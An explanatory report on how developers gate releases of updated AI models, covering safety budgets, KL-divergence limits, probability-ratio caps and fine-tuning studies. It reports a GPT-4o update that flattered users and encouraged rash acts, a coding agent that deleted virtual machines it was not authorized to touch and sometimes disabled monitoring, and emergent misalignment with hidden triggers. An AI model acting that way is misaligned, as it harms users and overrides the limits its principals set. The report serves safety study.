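# Staged rollout rules for updated AI models under a safety budget

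## What is decided when an updated model is released?

A staged rollout rule is a procedure for replacing an AI model in use with an updated version. The rule sets what evidence the new version needs before it reaches users, and how fast its share of users may grow afterwards. Such rules work with a safety budget, which is a limit on the harm or risk that an update may add, fixed before the results are in. Developers often have to decide whether to release an update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in the year after its launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August 2026 update, lists May and June versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that the August release replaced.

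### What an update changes

An update usually keeps the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and changes the later stages. OpenAI describes two later steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers that people or existing models wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score them on whether they are correct, safe and liked by users, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A developer may also fine-tune on narrow data for a single use, or switch to a later checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved further along in training. Each route produces a candidate model, the proposed replacement for the baseline model now in use, and the two answer the same message differently.

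A candidate can be better on average and worse on safety because harmful replies are too rare to affect the average much. Suppose a baseline gives a harmful reply in 20 of every 100,000 conversations. A candidate that gives a harmful reply in 60, and answers slightly better in the other 99,940, will probably win on user ratings and on most benchmarks.

Training can also trade one for the other. In April 2025 OpenAI combined several changes to GPT-4o that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward for thumbs-up feedback. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the model from telling people what they wanted to hear. The released version flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act rashly.

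The August 2026 update also improved some results and worsened others. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, the new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.0, compared with 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant, and it made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on difficult prompts. But in simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policy rose from 3.3% with the June version of the old model to 9.9% with the new one. OpenAI had seen no such increase in its trials with real users, and it released the model.

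An updated model can be less safe than the version it replaces. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misaligned behavior fell in five families and rose in four, though this is a small sample. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that updated GPT and Claude models refused far less often by default than earlier versions, while a newer Qwen model refused more. Fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more harm, but the study's scale puts refusals in its least harmful category, which makes the two hard to separate. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning on ordinary, benign datasets could also weaken a model's safety training, though less than malicious data did.

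*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), by contrast, found refusal and compliance fairly stable across generations within a model family. In the Llama models it tested, harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. But 0.12% is 120 in 100,000, so a test with that resolution could miss a jump from 20 to 60 per 100,000. Some updates are also safer, as OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer has to measure whether an update is safer or less safe, because the record doesn't support presuming either.

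### The terms of the decision

A model's policy assigns a probability to each possible reply in a given context. Suppose a user writes that he has stopped taking a prescribed medicine and feels wonderful. The baseline model urges him to call his doctor with probability 0.9 and congratulates him with probability 0.1. For the candidate model, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

KL divergence measures how far apart the two policies are. For a context $x$ and possible replies $y$, with $\pi_c$ for the candidate's policy and $\pi_b$ for the baseline's, it is

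$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c \,\|\, \pi_b) = \sum_y \pi_c(y \mid x)\,\ln \frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_b(y \mid x)}.$$

Here that gives $0.8\ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.1) \approx 0.044$ nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Identical policies give zero. The order of the models matters, and swapping them gives about 0.037. To compare whole models, one averages the measure over many contexts.

The harm rate is the share of conversations in which a model produces some defined harmful outcome. It depends on the traffic as much as on the model. The 9.9% above comes from conversations that OpenAI built to be difficult, and the company warns that such figures do not represent ordinary use. For ordinary use, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. (A turn is one message and its reply, so a rate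 per turn and a rate per conversation are different quantities.)

Expected harm is the average harm a policy causes, counting both how often things go wrong and how badly. If every harmful conversation counts as one unit, expected harm per conversation equals the harm rate. Multiplying that rate by the number of conversations gives the expected total, so a rate of 20 in 100,000 means 200 harmful conversations in a million.

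Offline evidence is what the developer learns about the candidate before users interact with it. Some of it comes from benchmarks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes another method, which takes real past conversations up to a user's message, has the candidate write the next reply, and counts the bad replies. The 8.6 figure comes from this method. Online evidence comes from people actually using the candidate. It reflects live behavior but includes few examples of rare harms, which is why OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) attaches wide error bars to its early online figures. If the true rate is 20 in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations would contain two harmful ones on average, but about one trial in seven would contain none, and about as many would contain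 four or more.

A confidence level sets how often a rule may err through such bad luck. At 95% confidence, the error probability (delta) is 0.05. If a developer submitted a hundred candidates that were all slightly too harmful, the rule would approve about five of them at most. The chance that an approved candidate is safe also depends on what the developer submits, so it need not be 95%. If most of the submitted candidates are too harmful, a good part of the approved ones will be too.

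### Four kinds of budget

"Safety budget" covers limits that differ in what they measure, and a developer may use any or all of them.

| Budget | Question | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm tolerance | How harmful may the candidate be and still replace the baseline? | Harmful conversations per 100,000 |
| Change limit | How far may the candidate's policy move from the baseline's? | Nats of KL divergence |
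| Rollout budget | How much extra harm may users bear while the developer is still finding out? | Extra harmful conversations |
| Update budget | Over a series of updates, how many changes for the worse may the developer expect to make? | Expected number of harmful replacements |

A candidate can satisfy one of these and break another. For example, a model that refused every request would meet almost any harm tolerance but would be very far from the baseline.

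A tolerance also allows an updated model to get somewhat worse, within a limit. In the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. OpenAI released the model anyway, reasoning that the absolute rate remained low and met its safety bar. A rule against any regression would have stopped the release, even though bad mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02% in the same forecast.

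The update budget comes from *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026), which plans a whole schedule of replacements in advance. It defines an update as unsafe if the new policy has a lower average value than the one it replaces, and it caps the expected number of unsafe updates. For example, twenty updates that each have a 5% chance of being unsafe use up a budget of one. A slight decline and a disaster each count as one unsafe update. If value means user satisfaction, an update that pleases most people and harms a few more counts as safe, so in this report value has to mean low expected harm.

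### The order of events

The developer first constrains training to keep the candidate within the change limit. It then tests the candidate offline and compares the harm estimate, with a margin for statistical error, against the tolerance. In the process OpenAI described in 2025, this stage included benchmarks, hands-on sessions with expert staff, and safety tests that could block a launch. A small number of users then got the candidate in an A/B test, which compares people using the new model with people using the old one. Any rollout budget starts to run down when the A/B test begins.

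Employees can be the first users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that monitoring internal use exposed behavior in a long-running model that earlier tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused the model before restoring limited access.

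Next the developer expands the release, holds it where it is, or withdraws the candidate. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on a Thursday in April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was too sycophantic, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took around 24 hours. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the good results from its offline tests and A/B test.

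A harm tolerance could not have stopped that launch, because nobody was counting sycophantic replies. A change limit doesn't require a list of harms in advance. That is much of its appeal, but it depends on whether distance from the old model tracks harm at all.

When a candidate passes, it becomes the baseline for the next update, and its harm rate becomes the standard for judging the next candidate.

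### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A developer runs an assistant that handles 10 million conversations a week. With the baseline model, 20 of every 100,000 conversations are harmful, or 2,000 a week. The developer will accept a candidate if the evidence shows, at 95% confidence, that its harm rate is at most 30 in 100,000. The rollout budget is 100 harmful conversations more than the baseline would have produced on the same traffic.

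A candidate exactly at the tolerance adds 10 harmful conversations per 100,000, so it uses up the rollout budget after a million conversations. That takes about 17 hours if every user has the candidate, or ten weeks if one user in a hundred has it. How quickly to expand from one in a hundred to every user is a separate problem.

Once released, a candidate at the tolerance adds 1,000 harmful conversations every week, ten times the whole rollout budget. The tolerance can be this much looser because it applies to a model that the developer has tested and wants for its other merits, while the rollout budget covers a period in which the candidate might turn out far worse than 30 in 100,000. A statistical rule cannot determine whether those merits are worth 1,000 harmful conversations a week.

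### What a single harm rate leaves out

So far each harmful conversation has counted the same. Suppose the baseline's 20 harmful conversations per 100,000 include 18 mild harms and 2 severe ones, while a candidate produces 8 mild and 4 severe. The candidate lowers the harm rate from 20 to 12 in 100,000, but whether it lowers expected harm depends on how heavily severe harms are weighted. If a severe harm counts as much as 50 mild ones, expected harm rises from 118 units to 208. If it counts as much as 4, expected harm falls from 26 to 24. The candidate has lower expected harm only if the weight is below 5, so someone has to choose the weight before the two models can be compared this way.

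One alternative is to grade harms and track each grade separately. OpenAI scores misbehavior by its coding agents from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers behavior that is part of a wider misaligned plan, which OpenAI had seen only in artificial tests. GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in both simulation and monitored internal use, though still rarely.

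Some of these harms are also permanent. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol could not find them under those names, so it picked three others without asking, killed their running processes and removed working files, possibly including work that existed nowhere else. Restoring the old model limits future harm but cannot undo this damage, so a rollout budget suits harms that a developer can tolerate in small numbers. Irreversible actions need a safeguard that applies before they happen, such as requiring the model to ask for confirmation before high-risk steps.

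The worst harms may be too rare to show up in any measured rate. A catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about once a week in the example, yet a trial of 100,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of containing it. The rarest new misbehavior that Williams and colleagues set out to detect was 300 times as common, at around 3 in 100,000. OpenAI therefore recommends targeted tests for risks of low prevalence and high severity, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* estimates severity as well as probability for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Such a harm needs its own limit, because it would count as only 1% of a rollout budget of 100 harmful conversations.

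## Does staying close to the old model limit harm?

Whether a change limit protects anyone depends on how the developer measures the candidate's distance from the baseline, and in which conversations. For KL divergence, the usual measure, the mathematical results are discouraging, though the experimental results are more favorable up to a point.

### Where the idea comes from

Change limits began in reinforcement learning as a way to avoid making a policy worse by accident. A learner collects data with its current policy, works out which actions look better, and shifts toward them. But the new policy leads to new situations, which the old data barely cover. In 2002 Sham Kakade and John Langford proposed conservative policy iteration, which moves only part of the way:

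$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\pi'.$$

Here $\pi'$ is the policy that looks better on the old data and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. They proved a guarantee of the form

$$\text{improvement} \;\ge\; \alpha G - c\,\alpha^2,$$

where $G$ is the gain predicted from the old data, and $c$ is larger when actions have consequences further into the future. The predicted gain grows with $\alpha$ and the possible error with $\alpha^2$, so if $G$ is positive, a small enough step must help. With $G = 1$ and $c = 10$, a step of 0.05 guarantees an improvement of 0.025, while a step of 0.2 guarantees nothing.

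If each conversation is a single message and reply, a staged rollout that sends a random share $\alpha$ of traffic to the candidate produces exactly this mixture. The harm rate then cannot rise by more than $\alpha$, however bad the candidate is. At a share of 1%, that still allows up to 1,000 extra harmful conversations in every 100,000.

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces the mixture with a limit on KL divergence:

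$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\,A(s,a)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)\big]\le\delta.$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is in situation $s$ than what the old policy would do on average. The trust region is the set of policies within a distance $\delta$ of the old one, close enough for the estimates to be usable. (Here $\delta$ is not an error probability.) Schulman and colleagues proved their guarantee for a limit on the largest divergence in any situation, but their practical algorithm limits the average divergence because nobody can check every situation. The new policy can therefore still behave very differently from the old one in rare situations.

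The guarantee also concerns average reward, so it protects against harm only to the extent that the reward penalizes harm. And because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy from the previous training step, a thousand small steps can produce a policy very different from the starting one. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, an online discussion of these methods, raises the concern that a small change in the distribution of actions can cause a large change in outcomes. For example, changing one word in a command can make it delete a different server.

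### The KL penalty in language models

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. Writing $r(x,y)$ for the reward of reply $y$ in context $x$, and taking the baseline as the reference, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi_c}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_c}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\,\|\,\pi_b)\Big].$$

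The coefficient $\beta$ sets a price on divergence. It doesn't set a maximum, so a large enough reward can pay for any amount of change. The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi_c(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_b(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reward signal mistakenly scores harmful replies 0.3 higher than all other replies. Thumbs-up ratings that favor flattery are a reward error of this kind. Harmful replies then become about 20 times as likely, and a baseline rate of 20 in 100,000 turns into 400. The whole change costs 0.008 nats.

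The reference is often the model that training started from, which may not be the deployed baseline. If a developer builds an update from an earlier checkpoint, a low penalty at the end of training doesn't show that the candidate is close to the deployed baseline. Someone has to measure that distance separately.

The units cause trouble too. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and training software often logs the average divergence per token. The divergence of a whole response is the expected sum over its tokens:

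$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{response}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_c}\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_c(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_b(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) logged a figure below about 0.0019 nats per token in one training run, though they warn that their sampling method makes it a rough diagnostic and not a proper estimate. Their model's replies averaged 750 tokens or more, and over 750 tokens even this small figure adds up to about 1.4 nats. A limit of 0.02 nats on a response of that length allows less than 0.00003 nats per token.

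### What a KL limit implies for harm

Let $H_b$ and $H_c$ be the harm rates of the baseline and the candidate on the same traffic, and let $\kappa$ be the divergence per response, averaged over that traffic. For simplicity, each conversation is one response. The difference between the harm rates cannot exceed the largest difference in probability that the two policies assign to any set of replies. Pinsker's inequality bounds that difference, which gives the result that Latif and colleagues use:

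$$|H_c - H_b| \;\le\; \sqrt{\kappa/2}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.02$ nats per response, the right-hand side is 0.1, so the limit allows the harm rate to change by up to 10 percentage points. That is 10,000 conversations in 100,000, compared with a baseline rate of 20 in 100,000.

Pinsker's inequality is crude for rare events, and it is possible to do better. Sort all replies into two groups, harmful and harmless, and compare only the probabilities of the groups. Merging outcomes in this way can never increase KL divergence, so

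$$H_c\ln\frac{H_c}{H_b} + (1-H_c)\ln\frac{1-H_c}{1-H_b} \;\le\; \kappa.$$

Setting $H_b = 0.0002$ and $\kappa = 0.02$ and solving numerically gives $H_c \approx 0.0075$. So the tighter bound still allows a rise from 20 harmful conversations in 100,000 to about 750. Here is what both bounds allow at several limits:

| KL limit per response (nats) | Highest harm rate per 100,000, Pinsker | Highest harm rate per 100,000, two-group bound |
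|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 340 | 30 |
| 0.001 | 2,300 | 110 |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 750 |
| 1.4 | 84,000 | 23,000 |

A better proof could not lower the figures in the last column, because a candidate can reach them. A candidate that makes every harmful reply about 38 times as likely, and lowers the probability of every other reply by less than 1%, has a KL divergence of exactly 0.02 nats from the old model. TRPO puts the old policy first in the divergence, and in that order a limit of 0.02 nats would allow even more, about 2,100 harmful conversations in 100,000.

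To guarantee the tolerance of 30 in 100,000, the developer would need a limit of about 0.00002 nats. Raising the chance of congratulating the man who had stopped his medicine from 10% to 20% moved the model 0.044 nats from the old one in that one context. An update that stayed under 0.00002 nats on average would barely change the model.

KL divergence weighs each change by how often the candidate produces the reply, so changes to rare replies add almost nothing. Tripling the harm rate from 20 to 60 in 100,000 adds only 0.00026 nats, about 1% of a limit of 0.02 nats.

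These are worst cases. In most updates, the divergence comes from changes in tone, format and knowledge. But the claim that a KL limit bounds harm is about the worst case, and for rare harms the bound is nearly useless.

### Capping the probability ratio

Suppose the developer instead forbids any reply from becoming more than $B$ times as likely as it was, in any context:

$$\pi_c(y\mid x)\;\le\;B\,\pi_b(y\mid x)\quad\text{for all } x, y.$$

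Adding this up over the harmful replies and averaging over contexts gives

$$H_c \;\le\; B\,H_b.$$

With $B = 1.5$, a baseline rate of 20 in 100,000 can rise to at most 30 in 100,000, which is the tolerance. The bound is proportional, so it also holds for harms that no test could measure. For example, a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations can become at most 1.5 times as common. Nobody has to identify the harmful replies in advance or agree on how much worse a severe harm is than a mild one.

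A ratio cap can accept candidates that a KL limit rejects, so it isn't just a stricter KL limit. A candidate that drops a third of the baseline's replies and makes all the others 1.5 times as likely satisfies the cap, but its divergence is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.4 nats. A KL limit of 0.02 would reject this candidate, whose harm rate cannot exceed 30, but could accept one whose harm rate is 750.

The cap also limits good replies. If the baseline solves a certain problem 10% of the time, the candidate is allowed to solve it at most 15% of the time. An update meant to teach the model something new will usually break the cap. Exempting improvements would require a way to recognize them, and therefore the same list of good and bad replies that the cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

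Longer responses make this harder still. The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so a cap of 1.001 on every token allows a ratio of up to 2.1 for a 750-token response. Keeping that response's ratio under 1.5 requires a cap of about 1.0005 per token.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training method from 2017, uses clipping, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability ratio beyond a set range, such as 20% either way. Clipping resembles a cap like this, but it compares the new policy with the one that wrote the latest batch of replies, not with the deployed baseline, and it doesn't forbid larger changes. Latif and colleagues used clipping in the same run but took only one training step per batch, so the two policies were identical whenever the software checked the ratio, and clipping had no effect.

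A developer could enforce a real cap on the ratio of the candidate's probability to the baseline's while the model is serving users. This requires running both models. The system drafts a reply with the candidate, computes its probability under the candidate ($\pi_c$) and the baseline ($\pi_b$), and accepts it with probability $\min(1, B\pi_b/\pi_c)$, redrafting otherwise. Redrafting loosens the cap a little. If the system accepts 90% of drafts in a given context, the effective cap there is $B/0.9$, so capping the ratio at 1.5 requires setting $B$ to 1.35. Conformal policy control is a related method that uses data from the baseline to set how far a candidate may depart from it.

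### What fine-tuning does to safety

The worst case matters less if real updates never come near it, so we need to know whether updates that move further from the old model do more harm in practice. Studies of fine-tuning have found two kinds of damage, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) separates. A fine-tuned model may become less willing to refuse harmful requests, which researchers found in 2023 can happen even with benign training data. Training on a narrow task may also make a model behave badly across unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

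There is some support for tracking an updated model's distance from the old one to catch lost refusals. *DataShield* (2026) ranks benign training examples by how much they threaten a model's safety training, and compares models fine-tuned on the 1,000 riskiest and the 1,000 least risky. On a set of harmful requests, the model trained on the low-risk data stayed very close to the original in KL divergence per token. Lost refusals show up on harmful requests, and an average over ordinary traffic would include few of those.

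Emergent misalignment is a harder test because the damage appears on topics far from the training data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code and the models began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts surveyed in advance failed to predict this. A limit that works without a list of expected harms should be most useful when the harms are this hard to predict.

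Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tried it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on bad answers in four domains, with and without a KL penalty toward the original model. Then they asked 24 general questions (eight questions in three formats each) and had another model judge the replies. The original model gave misaligned replies 0.08% of the time. The fine-tuned models did so at these rates:

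| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Trained domain, no penalty | Trained domain, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% | 0.38% | 51.60% | 25.69% |
| Legal | 25.29% | 2.21% | 22.73% | 8.73% |
| Medical | 19.75% | 1.58% | 51.73% | 35.77% |
| Security | 26.25% | 2.04% | 16.83% | 6.57% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the broad misalignment in every domain. The bounds don't guarantee such a large effect. But the remaining rates are about 5 to 28 times the original model's, so a developer with a tolerance of 1.5 times the baseline would have to reject all four models. Each score also comes from a single training run.

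The penalty also interfered with learning. In the last two columns, it suppresses the narrow behavior that the data taught, which is welcome here only because the data were bad. Kaczér and colleagues also invented an arithmetic task that swaps the meanings of the operators. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% accuracy on the swapped versions, while the model with the KL penalty stayed at 0 or 1%. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty (44.6%) than without it (41.6%). So how much the penalty interferes depends on how far the new task lies from what the model already does.

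A method with no distance limit did slightly better overall. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% extra examples of good behavior, chosen because misaligned models assigned them especially low probability. This reduced broad misalignment by 94% on average, and the model could still learn the swapped arithmetic.

The protection also seems to last only as long as the penalty does. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, which summarizes the same research as the similarly titled paper, describes a model whose misbehavior was kept narrow by a KL penalty. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the model reverted to general misalignment. If a developer ships a series of updates, one made without the penalty can therefore undo the benefit of an earlier one made with it.

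The size of these effects is uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is much more brittle than earlier work had implied, and sensitive to superficial features of the data. Differences in response length explained most of the models' apparent recovery after a few good examples. With lengths evened out, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned. This makes the exact percentages above less reliable, though the ranking of the defenses may well hold.

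### A limit holds only where someone measured it

A KL figure is an average over some set of prompts, and the bound on harm covers only traffic that resembles that set. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model can rarely misbehave on one set of prompts and do so much more often on another. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for answers as a Python string, the rate was 25%. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned replies to "I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its replies were misaligned when "road trip" was changed to "fishing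 trip".

None of the defenses in that study was a KL penalty, but the difficulty applies to any measurement. A developer who compared the two models only on prompts about road trips would see nothing wrong, whether they counted harmful replies or measured KL divergence.

Latif and colleagues explain the problem for KL limits. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests. During training they gave it a safety prompt telling it to refuse, and they removed the prompt at test time because real users of an open model may not include one. One of their methods was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each reply against other replies to the same prompt, with a KL penalty toward the starting model. The software computed the penalty with the safety prompt in place. The resulting figure doesn't measure how far the model's behavior moved in plain chat,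 because the same change to the weights can have different effects with and without the prompt.

For a small change $u$ in the weights, the divergence is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,u^{\top}F\,u,$$

where the matrix $F$ (the Fisher information) records how sensitive the model's replies are to each direction of change, on the training prompts and in the training format. Where $F$ is close to zero, the weights can move a long way at almost no cost. Those same directions may matter a great deal for other prompts.

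The results of that run fit this account. The logged divergence stayed small, and the validation score, measured with the safety prompt, rose from 0.845 at step 50 to 0.906 at step 150. But the unsafe rate in plain chat hardly moved, at 15.2% compared with 15.4% before training. Meanwhile accuracy on 200 math problems fell from 93% to 88%, partly because the model left 49 problems without a final answer, compared with 23 to 26 for the other versions. The low divergence figure went along with a noticeable change elsewhere. (The difference in math accuracy just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.)

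One alternative is to limit how far the weights move, which doesn't depend on any choice of prompts. Latif and colleagues compared two versions of another training method, identical except that one pulled the weights back toward their starting values. The version with the pull reached an unsafe rate of 9.9%, compared with 13.8% for the one without it. This is encouraging, but each figure comes from a single training run, and no formula converts a distance in weights into a harm rate.

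A model can become more harmful even when its weights stay the same. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can reason at length before answering. Turning on the reasoning mode raised the share of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, although the increase for the largest model could be chance. An update that switches on a mode like this needs its own comparison, even if it involves no retraining.

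### Limiting the share of prompts that get worse

Researchers have responded by focusing the limit on safety-relevant behavior. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) adds a KL penalty that gives more weight to safety-related tokens, and *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) strengthens the constraint when the estimated safety risk is high. Safe RLHF instead limits measured harm directly, and its high-confidence version adds a margin for statistical error.

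Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, object to averages altogether. If 95 safety prompts stay the same and 5 become far worse, the average may look acceptable. They propose a chance constraint, which limits the share of prompts that get worse by more than a set amount. Each safety prompt comes with a known safe reply $\tilde y_i$, and the degradation on that prompt is the drop in the log-probability of that reply:

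$$\Delta_i = \ln\pi_b(\tilde y_i\mid \tilde x_i) - \ln\pi_c(\tilde y_i\mid \tilde x_i).$$

The constraint lets $\Delta_i$ exceed a threshold $\tau$ on at most a share $\alpha$ of the prompts. The main experiments used $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, so the safe reply must keep at least about 90% of its old probability ($e^{-0.1}\approx 0.90$) on at least 95% of prompts. This is a kind of lower limit on the ratio of new to old probability, applied to replies known to be good.

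A count of violations jumps from one value to the next, which makes it useless for the gradual adjustments of training. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a smoother quantity that is never smaller than the true share:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(1+10(\Delta_i-0.1),\,0\big)\;\le\;0.05.$$

At each training step, the method checks whether the ordinary update would increase this quantity too fast. If it would, the method makes the smallest correction that satisfies the constraint; otherwise it applies the update unchanged.

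With these settings the expression simplifies to $\max(10\Delta_i, 0)$, so the constraint requires the average degradation to be at most 0.005, counting improvements as zero. This is still an average, but a better one, because gains on easy prompts can no longer offset losses on hard ones. The contrast with average-based methods is therefore less sharp than the paper's title suggests.

In a severe test, Entesari and Fazlyab trained three open models on safe replies, then fine-tuned them on three ordinary tasks using data that was half harmful examples. They used an automatic classifier to score the replies to 700 harmful prompts. For Qwen-3.5-4B on grade-school math, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful replies from 35% to 64%, while the chance-constrained method held it at 36%. Math accuracy rose from 17% to 63% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 27% with the constraint.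 The constraint therefore prevented nearly all of the increase in harmful replies, but also most of the gain in accuracy. On two text-classification tasks, the constrained method kept the same model's share of harmful replies at 34%, and its accuracy was within a few points of the best methods.

Across all three models, the share of harmful replies stayed about where it was before the poisoned fine-tuning. The method did less well on the worst prompts, the ones it is supposed to protect. For Qwen-3.5-9B, the classifier's harm score at the 90th percentile of prompts rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86, while SafeLoRA, a simpler method that edits the model after training, kept it at 0.76 to 0.78.

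Another problem is that the old model may itself be harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B, the safety training that preceded the experiment had raised the share of harmful replies from 55% to 79%, and the method then kept it at 79%. Any limit set relative to a baseline allows the harm already present in that baseline, so a developer still needs an absolute harm tolerance.

The constraint also doesn't translate directly into a harm rate for ordinary users. Suppose one conversation in a hundred involves a request like those in the safety set. If 5% of those conversations go from safe to harmful, that adds 50 harmful conversations per 100,000, five times the tolerance in the worked example. As Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge, the constraint applies to the probability of one fixed safe reply, not to what the model writes. It also roughly doubles the time each training step takes.

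### When the danger sits in a small change

A more basic objection applies to every limit of this kind except a strict ratio cap. A dangerous policy may be very close to a safe one, because the danger can come from a small part of the model's behavior. Random drift is unlikely to reach that part, but training pushes the model toward whatever scores well. If the reward has a flaw, training may use all of the allowed change to exploit it.

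A small change in how often a model refuses can cause a large rise in harm. Latif and colleagues note earlier findings that a model's safety training may be concentrated in the opening tokens of its replies. Suppose one conversation in a thousand contains a certain dangerous request. The baseline complies 1% of the time and the candidate 50% of the time, and the models differ only in whether the reply opens with a refusal. The divergence is 1.6 nats for that request but only 0.0016 nats averaged over all traffic, which is 8% of a limit of 0.02. Harmful conversations still rise from 20 to 69 in 100,000, more than twice the tolerance.

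The penalty may also fail to prevent harmful longer plans. One participant in the discussion of *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, keeping the model from writing gibberish but not from writing elegant paragraphs that lead to cheating on its task. Nobody in the discussion tests this intuition, but it fits the arithmetic, since one bad decision in a long response adds little to the average divergence per token.

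A change limit can still help because it can be combined with other safeguards. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes such limits as a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophic policies, even though they mean giving up the highest-scoring ones. Removing nine-tenths of a harm that experts had failed to foresee is useful, even if the remaining tenth is too much to allow release. A candidate that stays close to the baseline on most traffic is also easier to judge, because the baseline's record remains relevant.

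Given this objection, developers should measure divergence separately for harmful requests, each prompt format and each mode in which people will use the model. Limiting only the average over all traffic is close to the worst choice. In the refusal example, divergence on the dangerous request was a thousand times the overall average, so measuring harmful requests separately would have revealed the change at once. A large value in any group is a reason to test that group more before release, but small values in every group are not enough to approve the candidate.

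## What does safe policy improvement guarantee?

Safe policy improvement, a branch of reinforcement learning, judges a new policy by its results instead of its distance from the old one. A learner receives a baseline policy and a record of what happened while that policy was in use, and it may not experiment. From the record alone, it has to produce a policy that is very probably no more than slightly worse than the baseline:

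$$\Pr\big(V(\pi_c) \ge V(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \;\ge\; 1-\delta.$$

$V(\pi)$ is the expected value of a policy, $\zeta$ is the largest loss of value that the developer will accept, and $\delta$ is the error probability. For the assistant in the worked example, value can be defined as the negative of the harm rate. With $\zeta$ at 10 in 100,000 and $\delta$ at 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the candidate's harm rate is no more than 10 in 100,000 above the baseline's.

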